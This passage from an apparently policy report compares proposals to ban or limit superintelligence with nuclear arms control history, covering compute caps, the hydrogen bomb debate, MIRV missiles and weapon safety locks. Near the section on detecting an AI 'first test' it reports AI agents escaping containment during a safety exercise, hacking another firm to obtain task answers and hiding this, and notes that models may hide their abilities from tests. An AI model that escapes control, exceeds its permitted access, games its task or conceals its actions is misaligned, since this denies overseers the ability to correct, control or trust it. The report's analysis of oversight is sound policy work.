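The most detailed recent proposal for a stricter regime comes from MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI development short of superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which could take decades. They reject a pause by one country because they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the two countries alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

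Their draft limits the compute used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that much compute. The coalition would also track AI chips, ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and if necessary disrupt projects outside the agreement.

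The compute limit works like the consultants' rule on uranium mines. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations violates it whether the company is trying to build a superintelligence or a better translator, so inspectors needn't judge its motives. But physics determines which materials can sustain a chain reaction, while nothing similar sets how much computation a dangerous model needs. If better algorithms made training three times as efficient each year, then after two years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ now, more than twice what went into DeepSeek-R1. This is a large part of why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research and be able to revise the limits.

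The consultants also worried that a body that only policed a field would soon stop understanding it, so they wanted the Authority to do its own research on explosives. For the same reason, an agency that enforced a ban on superintelligence would need some researchers whose work came close to what it prohibited, and other countries would need to trust them.

Scher and colleagues avoid Baruch's quarrel over voting by giving control to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. China would start with half the seats, a much better position than the Soviet Union had in the Commission. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up the American lead, that verification could leak secrets, and that the agreement lacks political support today.

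*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, takes the failure of the Baruch Plan as proof that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's interest, and recommends making the step politically easier. It also describes the loss of power in arms control as largely symbolic, but Stalin's loss would have been real, because inspectors would have found his plants. A government asked to reveal all its AI data centres would have similar worries, and careful presentation would not remove them.

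Signore Galilei concludes that an agency with limited and specific enforcement powers may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The nuclear record supports this prediction about what governments will accept. It gives less reason to think such an agency would be enough, since the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads under the partial arrangements they did accept.

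### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI by much less than it led the Soviet Union in atomic weapons in 1946, when it alone had bombs. China's best open models are only a few months behind. China would therefore give up less under a freeze at equal levels than Stalin would have under the Baruch Plan. The United States would give up more, because the Baruch Plan let the leader keep its advantage until the end, while a low ceiling on compute would remove it at the start. Such a ceiling would also make American companies' larger supply of the most advanced chips much less useful.

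But a short lead gives the trailing side a reason to wait. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up within a year, they may prefer to negotiate then. Unreleased models also give each government something like Wallace's first card, because its rival doesn't know how far it has progressed.

Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to the journalist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China referred in its account to keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement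 in the written statements.

The arrangement Bessent described resembles Stimson's covenant of 1945. It is a promise about how to use a technology, with no limit on building a more powerful version and no obvious way for the other side to check compliance. The incident channel is a smaller commitment, but either country can use it without first revealing where its data centres are or what its best models can do. The Baruch Plan included no first step for Stalin that required so little.

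## Attempts to stop new weapons before their first test

The Baruch Plan depended on inspectors because the plants that make bomb material already existed and looked much like peaceful ones. A ban on a weapon that nobody has tested yet can be far easier to check. Some American advisers recognised this in time about the hydrogen bomb, between 1949 and 1952, and others did in the late 1960s about missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, but the United States tested both weapons anyway.

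### The advisers' report of October 1949

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, and to spend as heavily on it as on the first atomic weapons. The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer.

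The General Advisory Committee (1949) had no objection to nuclear weapons as such. It asked for more bomb material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use. But none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super, although they gave it a better than even chance of working within five years. (It took three years and two days.)

The committee expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area. A blast spreads in three dimensions, so the radius of damage grows with the cube root of the energy, and the area grows with the energy to the power of two-thirds. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy therefore damages 100 times the area. For this reason, the committee doubted that the Super would destroy a square mile more cheaply than ordinary atomic bombs. But it could devastate a vast area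 at once, which meant killing enormous numbers of civilians.

Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. They hoped the example would help to limit war, and thought the existing atomic bombs could answer a Soviet Super if one were ever used. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate at Columbia, signed a separate opinion. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. Even without control machinery, they wrote, other countries could very probably detect work on the weapon once it led to a test. Fermi told a hearing in 1954 that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*,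 ed. Polenberg, 2002).

### Why a test ban would largely have enforced itself

The committee explained that only a real explosion could show whether a design for the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, worked. The Hiroshima bomb had been used without a prior test, but its mechanism was simple and physicists understood it well. They understood much less about how fusion fuel would behave under extreme heat and pressure. No general would rely on a hydrogen bomb that had never been tested, and nobody could hide a test of that size. An American aircraft over the Pacific had picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test within five days. Under a test ban, a country could work on designs in secret for years, but it could not get a proven weapon without being detected.

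McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described in The New York Review of Books in 1982 how a ban on hydrogen bomb tests could have worked. The American and Soviet governments would each have agreed not to set off any fusion explosion large enough to release debris into the international atmosphere. Theoretical work could have continued. Checking compliance would not have required entering Soviet territory, so the ban would have avoided the dispute over inspection that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

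A treaty would still have had to specify how much fusion to allow. The committee itself favoured "boosting", in which a little fusion makes a fission bomb more efficient, and in May 1951 the United States used a fission bomb to ignite a small sample of fusion fuel. A limit on total yield, at around a megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT), might have been simpler. It would have allowed some small fusion weapons, but the committee had already concluded that those would be no better value than fission bombs.

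### Truman's decision and the design of 1951

The five commissioners split three to two against the Super. Truman then sought advice from the defence secretary, from David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, and from Dean Acheson, who was now secretary of state. The Commission's memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, described a bomb that would obliterate 100 or more square miles. Acheson could not see why American restraint would lead Stalin to hold back, and neither Oppenheimer nor Conant gave him a good reason. The Fermi–Rabi proposal didn't rely on Stalin following America's example, but Bundy found no evidence that Acheson studied it.

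On 31 January 1950 the three advisers took their recommendation to Truman in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when the advisers nodded, he said that America had no choice.

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he had, but that they were the wrong options. Officials had kept the matter secret, and few of them knew enough to suggest alternatives. George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Rabi later regretted that the committee had left the lobbying to the other side. Bundy also blames polarization. On 21 October Oppenheimer thought that some exploration of the Super was unavoidable, but by the end of the month he opposed any development. Bundy suspects that Oppenheimer's disgust with the Super's promoters had made him less able to see a compromise.

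Truman had ordered a weapon that nobody knew how to make. In August 1950, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), it was "still impossible to say" whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible. The main question was whether a fusion "flame" would travel down a cylinder of deuterium or lose its heat too fast, the same kind of energy balance that physicists had worked out for the air. Early in 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a way around the problem, which was to use X-rays from a fission bomb to squeeze a separate package of fusion fuel before it ignited, because dense fuel burns faster. Oppenheimer later said this design was so "technically sweet" that one could not argue against it. The committee's 1949 case against the Super had rested partly on doubts that it would work, and the new design removed that part of the case.

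### The 1952 proposal to wait

In April 1952 Acheson appointed a panel on disarmament led by Oppenheimer. Vannevar Bush was a member. Bundy was the panel's secretary, so he had some personal stake in the history he later wrote. The panel proposed postponing the first hydrogen bomb test, due that autumn, and using the delay to see whether the Soviet Union would agree to a ban. The members argued that the test would be a point of no return, and that an incoming president should not take office with it already done. They also worried that debris from the test would help Soviet scientists.

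Bush took the case for a delay to Acheson, who would not try to stop a programme with so much momentum. When the idea reached a committee of the National Security Council in October, Defence Secretary Robert Lovett wanted it dropped at once and any papers on it destroyed. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test in order to seek a ban.

On 1 November 1952, three days before the presidential election, the United States exploded the device at Enewetak in the Pacific. The explosion had a yield of 10.4 megatons, about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and destroyed the island where the device stood. The device needed a refrigeration plant to keep its deuterium liquid, so no aircraft could have carried it. The United States first tested designs that were practical as weapons in Operation Castle, the 1954 test series that began with Castle Bravo.

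| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First fission test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| Government orders work on a hydrogen bomb | January 1950 | February 1950 |
| First test with some fusion | May 1951 | August 1953 (0.4 megatons) |
| First test of a bomb with separately compressed fusion fuel | November 1952 (10.4 megatons) | November 1955 (1.6 megatons) |

### Would the Soviet Union have stopped?

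Andrei Sakharov, who led much of the Soviet design work on the hydrogen bomb before he became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentii Beria, from building it, because they already understood what it could do. He thought they would have taken an American suspension of work for a trick or a sign of weakness. The dates support him, since his group started in 1948, well before Truman decided to pursue the bomb, although the formal Soviet order came less than four weeks after Truman's announcement.

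This is strong evidence against the majority's plan to set an example. It is weaker evidence against a mutual test ban, because such a ban did not depend on Stalin giving up his ambition. He could have signed and had Sakharov continue his calculations, but he would have had no proven bomb until he visibly broke the agreement by testing one. The case for a ban therefore depends largely on how badly a breach would have hurt the United States. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared the two programmes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and in a book. He found that even if the Americans had done nothing until the Soviet test of August 1953, they would have had time to catch up, and their much larger stock of fission bombs would have protected them until they did. In November 1952 the United States tested a pure fission bomb of half a megaton,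 which was more powerful than the Soviet fusion device tested the following summer.

York also thought that without the American test the Soviets would probably have reached their 1955 design much later, since the test showed them that a much better method existed. A 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that fallout from the test could also have revealed that the fuel had been strongly compressed, and reports that British scientists learned the principle this way from a Soviet test in 1955. Sakharov, however, recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of the American explosion, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

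The historian Barton Bernstein's 1989 article *Crossing the Rubicon*, which draws on government papers about the 1952 proposal, also treats it as a possible missed opportunity. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. Stalin probably would have refused, since a ban would have preserved the American lead in fission bombs. But he died in March 1953, four months after the test, and a short postponement would have put the offer before his successors and a new American president. Given York's estimate of the American margin, the delay would have done the United States little harm, so I find it hard to justify not proposing the ban.

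The danger of the hydrogen bomb was clear by October 1949, when the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission described both the weapon and a way to forestall it. A month earlier, the method that could have been used to check a ban had detected the Soviet atomic test. The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb design in 1952. A treaty adopted in 2017 bans all nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. The nearest substitute that any of those countries accepted was the partial test ban of 1963, which only moved their tests underground. If that treaty counts as the tool for controlling the weapon, it came 11 years after the first test.

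### Missiles with several warheads, 1968–1975

In the 1960s American engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a system called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). After the rocket burns out, a small manoeuvring stage called the bus aims at one target, releases a warhead, adjusts its course and releases the next. The Americans wanted MIRVs mainly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences.

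MIRVs also made it more attractive to strike first. An attacker might aim two warheads at each enemy missile silo to be confident of destroying the missile inside. If each of the attacker's missiles carries one warhead, it uses two missiles for every one it destroys, whereas a single missile with ten warheads can destroy five. If both sides have such missiles, whoever fires first gains a great deal, and each side has reason to fear that the other will fire first.

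A ban on missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) would have been easiest to verify before the flight tests. The bus, the stage that releases the warheads, takes many flights to perfect. Each flight covers thousands of kilometres, and the other side can use radars and ships to observe the warheads separating. After the tests, the missile goes into a silo with its warheads hidden under a nose cover. Satellites can be used to count silos, but not the warheads on each missile. Counting those requires opening the missile, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have allowed at the time.

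The United States flew both of its new MIRV missiles, Minuteman III and Poseidon, for the first time on 16 August 1968. Some officials had wanted to wait because arms talks with the Soviet Union were expected soon. In April 1970, twenty months after the first flights, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend further deployment of strategic weapons. That spring, each side's negotiators made proposals the other could not accept. The Americans offered to ban testing and deployment but insisted on inspectors in the Soviet Union. The Soviets, who had not yet tested a MIRV, proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests, which would have let them catch up. The first Minuteman IIIs entered service in June.

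The arms agreement of May 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers but left out MIRVs. The two countries also agreed to limit missile defences, which removed the main reason for having MIRVs, but the American programme went on. The United States eventually put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman IIIs and about ten on each of 496 Poseidons, or some 6,600 warheads on 1,046 missiles, without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in 1975, on larger missiles that could carry more. In December 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had managed the talks for President Nixon, told reporters he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about "a MIRVed world".

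A ban in 1968 would also have had difficulties. That August the Soviets began testing a missile with three warheads. American analysts could see the flights well enough, but they argued for more than a year over whether the missile could aim each warhead separately. Still, the side that was behind had less to lose from a ban before either side had tested than from a later one, which would have frozen the other side's advantage.

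The danger of MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target, and the means of checking a ban on them were both known by 1968, the year of their first flight. Negotiators limited them in a treaty signed in 1979, again 11 years after the first flight. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified the treaty, but both broadly observed it. Because the warheads were hidden inside the missiles, the treaty counted every missile of a type as carrying the largest number ever tested on it. This rule still relied on watching flight tests.

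### From the hydrogen bomb to superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that people overrate the atomic bomb's part in the terrors of the Cold War. The Hiroshima bomb did roughly as much damage in one explosion as hundreds of bombers had already done to Tokyo. Seven years later, a single hydrogen bomb had more explosive power than all the bombs of the Second World War. He expects a similar jump from human-level AI, which would do work people already do, to superintelligence. He blames many of the Cold War's dangers on planners who replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without rethinking their war plans. This suggests that rules designed for human-level AI may be badly wrong for superintelligence.

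A fission bomb sets off a hydrogen bomb, and in Aschenbrenner's forecast human-level AI similarly sets off superintelligence by automating AI research. He estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.2 each year, which compounds to 100,000 over a decade. Millions of automated researchers might make that decade of progress in a year or less. He accepts that a shortage of chips for experiments could slow them down, but doubts it would prevent a tenfold acceleration.

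So far the measured speed-up is smaller. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Governments used the seven years between the first atomic bomb and the first hydrogen bomb poorly, and they will have much less time with AI if Aschenbrenner is right about the next step.

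Aschenbrenner uses the hydrogen bomb to show how big the step to superintelligence could be. He doesn't discuss the attempts to stop the bomb in that passage, and elsewhere in the series he wants the United States to keep its lead. Truman's advisers also presented the choice as racing or falling behind, and Bundy thought this framing kept them from considering a ban.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence in advance

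Several people now want to ban superintelligence before it exists. In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined a call to prohibit it until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The call does not specify how to enforce the ban. MIRI's draft treaty would enforce a similar aim by limiting the computation used in training. In March, Bernie Sanders's Senate office drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes safety laws. By September there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

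In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" would have extended the ban to human-level AI, which Aschenbrenner compares to the atomic bomb, as well as superintelligence, which he compares to the hydrogen bomb. When the sponsors released the full bill on 23 September, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the definition as AI that exceeds human ability. The bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison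 sentences of up to 20 years. Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass Congress, though some employees of leading AI companies support it.

The bill would ban superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" traits, so it could apply before superintelligence exists. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these traits, including the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, help design biological weapons, and automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work, and the ban would cover systems that a company uses only internally.

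Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Fermi and Rabi's proposal also targeted a weapon for what it could do, with good reason, since a ban would have been much harder to agree on after the first test. The magazine's objection about precursors is stronger. The sponsors say today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. If so, the bill would outlaw models already in use, and Congress, like the Senate in 1970, would be voting on a capability after its developers had tested it.

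A ban on AI would also sacrifice more benefits than a ban on the Super would have. The General Advisory Committee knew of no civilian use for a hydrogen bomb, whereas Casar hopes that AI will bring medical breakthroughs. He has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thinks this bill might win Republican votes. It would leave most uses of AI alone, but the work it banned would happen inside companies, where outsiders are least likely to see it.

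### What would count as a first test of an AI system?

The hydrogen bomb's first test made a good trigger for a ban because nobody could have a reliable weapon without it, outsiders could detect it, and it came before anyone had a stockpile. No single event in an AI system's development has all three properties. The comparison of AI development with these tests and with MIRV flights is this report's own. AI writers have mostly used the hydrogen bomb to argue about power and speed.

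| Possible "first test" | Could outsiders detect it? | Would it reveal a dangerous ability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A very large training run begins | Partly, from chips and electricity use | No |
| The company tests the finished model | Only if it lets them in | Yes, if the tests are good and the model does not hide what it can do |
| The company puts the model to work internally | Only if it lets them in | Often, but the danger has begun |
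| The company releases the model | Yes | Often, but the company may have used it for months |

Public release is the easiest event to detect but the least useful, because a company could profit from a model, or lose control of it, while keeping it for internal use. A company can start using a model before anyone understands what it can do, whereas an untested hydrogen bomb was useless to a general.

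Even the company running an AI system may not notice right away when it does something dangerous. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers for their task. The agents tried to hide what they were doing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. By comparison, the United States took five days to detect the first Soviet nuclear test, in Kazakhstan in 1949.

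Data centres are more like missile silos. Satellites can count them but can't see which models run inside, just as they couldn't see the warheads under a missile's cover. A freeze on construction would limit the number of data centres but not how much their chips could do, much as the 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads, multiplied the warheads on American missiles by about six. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, better algorithms would make existing chips about 300 times as productive in five years (10^2.5 ≈ 316).

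The start of a large training run is probably the best available trigger for oversight, because it comes before the capability and a company can't easily avoid it. But it doesn't reveal what the model will be able to do, so a rule based on it would catch many harmless systems. Outside evaluators would need access from that point on, even to models the company never intends to release. The MIRV negotiators could postpone deciding who would look under a missile's cover because they could rely on flight tests instead, but AI inspectors would have to examine the models themselves from the start.

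## Locks and safety devices inside nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons also endangered the countries that built them. A warhead might burn in a crash, fall out of an aircraft, or come under the control of someone with no authority to use it. American engineers eventually developed good protection against all these dangers, but most of it came years after the weapons were introduced, and some weapons never received it.

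### Keeping the core out of the bomb

On the flight to Hiroshima, Captain William Parsons of the US Navy loaded the explosive charge that would fire one piece of the bomb's uranium into the other. He waited until after take-off because he had seen bombers crash leaving the same island and didn't want a complete bomb on board if it happened again. The bomb also had safing plugs, which kept the firing circuit open until a crewman swapped them for live ones. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* starts its history of safety devices with these plugs. The tutorial was written by engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons.

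After the war, designers made Parsons's improvised procedure routine. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes bombs whose nuclear material came as a separate capsule. Crews carried the capsule in a container called a birdcage and put it into the bomb during the flight. If the aircraft crashed before then, the bomb's conventional explosives might go off, but there could be no nuclear explosion. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) gives the example of a bomber that crashed near Albuquerque in 1950 with a bomb on board. There was no danger of a nuclear blast because the bomb did not yet contain its nuclear material.

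This arrangement protected people well, but inserting the capsule took time, and by the mid-1950s the Air Force expected little warning of an attack. It was also impossible to insert a capsule into a missile warhead in flight. From 1957 the United States deployed sealed weapons, with the nuclear material already inside the explosives. The old safeguard had worked for a decade but could not be used with the new design, and the sealed weapons entered service before engineers had an equally good replacement.

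### One-point safety

In an implosion bomb, detonators all around a ball of explosive go off almost simultaneously, and the blast squeezes the plutonium inside evenly from every side. An accident, such as a bullet strike or a fire, is far more likely to set off the explosive in one place. The blast then pushes the plutonium unevenly, and in a well-designed weapon the plutonium flies apart before many nuclei have split.

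American designers call a weapon one-point safe if setting off its explosive at the worst possible single point has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT. The standard is strict, because splitting about a tenth of a milligram of plutonium releases that much energy.

In the 1950s it was hard to calculate whether a design met this standard. In the winter of 1955–56 designers tested four devices in Nevada by setting off the explosive in each at a single point, and one gave a small nuclear yield. Doubts about several weapons came up again during a moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961. Los Alamos then ran 35 secret experiments with much less nuclear material than a real weapon contains. The experimenters added material step by step, as Enrico Fermi had with his pile, until their instruments picked up a trace of fission. The largest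 experiment released less energy than half a pound of TNT.

### Sensors and switches

One-point safety covers accidents in which the explosives detonate from a single point. It does not help if an accident sends electricity to the detonators and they fire as designed. To prevent that, engineers put switches in the firing circuit and added environmental sensing devices. computer.rip's *Nuclear safety* (2023), a blog post, explains that the sensing devices let a weapon fire only under conditions typical of its intended use. A missile warhead, for example, might have to detect the acceleration of a launch. The W-25, a warhead for an air-to-air rocket and one of the first sealed designs, had no such sensor until its second version.

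An accident can resemble an attack. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber lost its right wing near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of nearly 4 megatons each fell out as the plane broke up. One bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. The other came down by parachute, as it would have over a target, and went through several of its arming steps in order. A switch that the crew had left on "safe" stopped the sequence. A Sandia supervisor who reviewed the case in 1969 wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a catastrophe.

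Such switches ran on 28 volts, the ordinary supply of the aircraft. Plummer and Greenwood say that accidents can quite easily put 28 volts across a switch's terminals. They also criticise how engineers had calculated the risk. Analysts had built elaborate models of how a weapon would behave in a fire, which assumed that solder would melt and break the circuit, or that a short circuit would disable the weapon. They were relying on "charred insulation or melted solder" to keep the weapon safe. Some of these assumptions had no technical basis, and wiring and circuit boards behave unpredictably in a fire.

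In 1964, a B-58 bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana and burned. Its five bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not considered. Wolfgang says this showed the need for a general method, since nobody could list every kind of accident in advance.

### Palomares, Thule and the limits of 1968

Two accidents then spread plutonium outside American bases. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 hit its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain. Explosives in two of its four bombs went off on the ground, and the Americans shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and plants home. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. None of the eight bombs produced a nuclear explosion, very likely because of the earlier work on one-point safety.

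Both bombers had been flying with live weapons so that some of the force would survive a surprise attack. The flights ended the day after the Thule crash. On 14 March Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defence Department with the weapons builders, set numerical limits for new weapons:

- In normal storage and handling, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime.
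- In a fire, crash or other abnormal event, it must not exceed one in a million each time a warhead goes through one.

The American stockpile had peaked the year before at about 31,000 warheads. If every one had met the first limit, the chance that any of them would explode in ordinary storage would have been about 1 in 32,000 over the life of the stockpile (31,000 × 10⁻⁹).

Plummer and Greenwood count 32 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each involved two warheads on average, that makes 64 exposures, and at the limit of one in a million per exposure, the total risk of a nuclear explosion would be about 1 in 16,000. But warheads far worse than the limit could easily have gone through the same accidents without a nuclear explosion. Even if the chance were 4.6 per cent per exposure, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of none in 64, since 0.954⁶⁴ ≈ 0.05. Officials therefore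 couldn't tell from thirty years without an accidental nuclear explosion whether their weapons met the limit or missed it by a factor of 46,000. Albert Madansky, a statistician at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1958 against taking comfort from a record without an explosion.

### Strong links and weak links

Sandia set up an independent group in 1968 to study weapons in abnormal conditions. The group's work led to an approach that did not require predicting each accident in detail.

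Engineers put the parts essential for a nuclear explosion behind a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. So that the weapon can still work, the barrier has a gate called the strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that opens only for a particular signal. Plummer and Greenwood describe the signal as a pattern of typically 24 events, each from one of two separate drivers. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible patterns of that length. Most strong links jam after one mistake and will not accept another attempt. Engineers also choose patterns unlike anything a broken generator or a lightning strike would produce.

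A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier, so the design includes a weak link, a part that fails early and that the weapon can't fire without. This is usually the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators. Its materials melt at a fairly low temperature, so burning jet fuel disables the weapon before the barrier fails. Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to break long before the steel around it melts.

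Most weapons have two strong links in series. One opens for a signal that shows human intent, and the other for a signal that shows the weapon is on a proper flight path. Using two links also makes testing practical. To be 95 per cent confident that a device fails no more than one time in *n*, engineers need about 3*n* trials without a failure. Showing that a single device fails no more than one time in a million would therefore take about three million trials, far more units than anyone would build. If the limit is one in a thousand, each of two devices needs only about 3,000 trials, and if they fail independently, the chance of both failing is one in a million.

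The million-to-one figure holds only if the two links fail independently. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that defeats both at once. The combined risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than that figure. For this reason Sandia uses different mechanisms for the two links. Engineers also found that an accident could bypass both links. If it tore the weapon open, it could put a current directly into the cables that run from the firing system to the detonators. A later type of strong link, designed at Livermore, keeps a small explosive pellet out of line between the detonator and the main charge, so a stray current fires only the detonator.

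Another safety group, with its own funding and managers, reviews each new weapon. According to Plummer and Greenwood, this group lists where the design departs from the safety principles, rather than calling the weapon good or acceptable. This leaves less room to negotiate over what counts as passing.

### Why so many weapons went without

Sandia Lab News (2013) dates the first strong links to the 1960s. The first generation of devices built on the new approach came in about 1973, and the first weapon with the full set entered the stockpile in 1977. Older weapons stayed in service. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, wrote to the government that several types of weapon in the stockpile fell short of modern safety standards and that it should refit or retire them. One was a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert at their bases. The Air Force kept it on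 those bombers until June 1990.

An accident near Damascus, Arkansas, shows the danger such delays could create. On 18 September 1980 a repairman dropped a wrench socket down a missile silo. It bounced into the missile and punctured a fuel tank. Hours later the fuel exploded and killed an airman. The 9-megaton warhead, a design from the early 1960s, landed outside the silo without exploding.

Safety measures cost money and could reduce a weapon's performance. In the 1970s the weapons laboratories began using insensitive high explosive, which survives fires, bullets and crashes that might set off the ordinary kind. It would probably have prevented the contamination at Palomares. But it holds only about two-thirds as much energy for its weight, so a warhead that uses it has to be bigger and heavier. The Navy chose the ordinary explosive for its new submarine warhead in the 1980s because it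 wanted a small warhead and a long-range missile.

In December 1990 a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that about half of American warheads had the modern electrical safety design and about a quarter had the insensitive explosive. In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons still had no strong links that needed a unique signal, partly because there was no room for them inside. Sandia Lab News reports that by 2013 a factory in Kansas City had built its thousandth strong link for a refurbished submarine warhead.

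### Permissive action links

Strong links protect against accidents, while permissive action links (PALs) are coded locks that protect against unauthorised use. Nuclear Weapon Archive explains that a PAL requires two codes at about the same time, so that no single person can arm the weapon. The earliest locks on nuclear weapons were ordinary mechanical combination locks.

In October 1958 Fred Iklé, working with Madansky and a psychiatrist at RAND, finished a study of how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without authorization. The study recommended coded locks, among other measures. Engineers at Sandia were already working on a suitable switch, though the military had not asked for one.

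In December 1960 members of the congressional committee on atomic energy toured bases in Europe where American bombs were ready for allied air forces to use. The law required the United States to keep control of these bombs. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the trip, remembered seeing allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and a single young American soldier guarding them with a rifle. He didn't see how the soldier could stop a pilot who decided to take off. When he got home he went to Sandia, saw the device the engineers had, and helped take it to the new president's advisers.

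Many officers disliked the idea of locks because a lost code or a jammed lock might leave them unable to fire in a war. Some also resented the suggestion that they needed to be locked out. Others favoured locks because commanders could safely spread locked weapons over more sites. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO. His order did not cover the Navy or the bombers and missiles of Strategic Air Command.

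Politics drove the adoption of locks, unlike that of strong links. Kennedy's government worried about allies, and about coups in countries that hosted American weapons, so the weapons in Europe had locks by the mid-1960s. Strategic bombers got coded switches in the 1970s. Until 1997, the crew of a missile submarine could physically launch without a code from outside the submarine.

### The eight zeros

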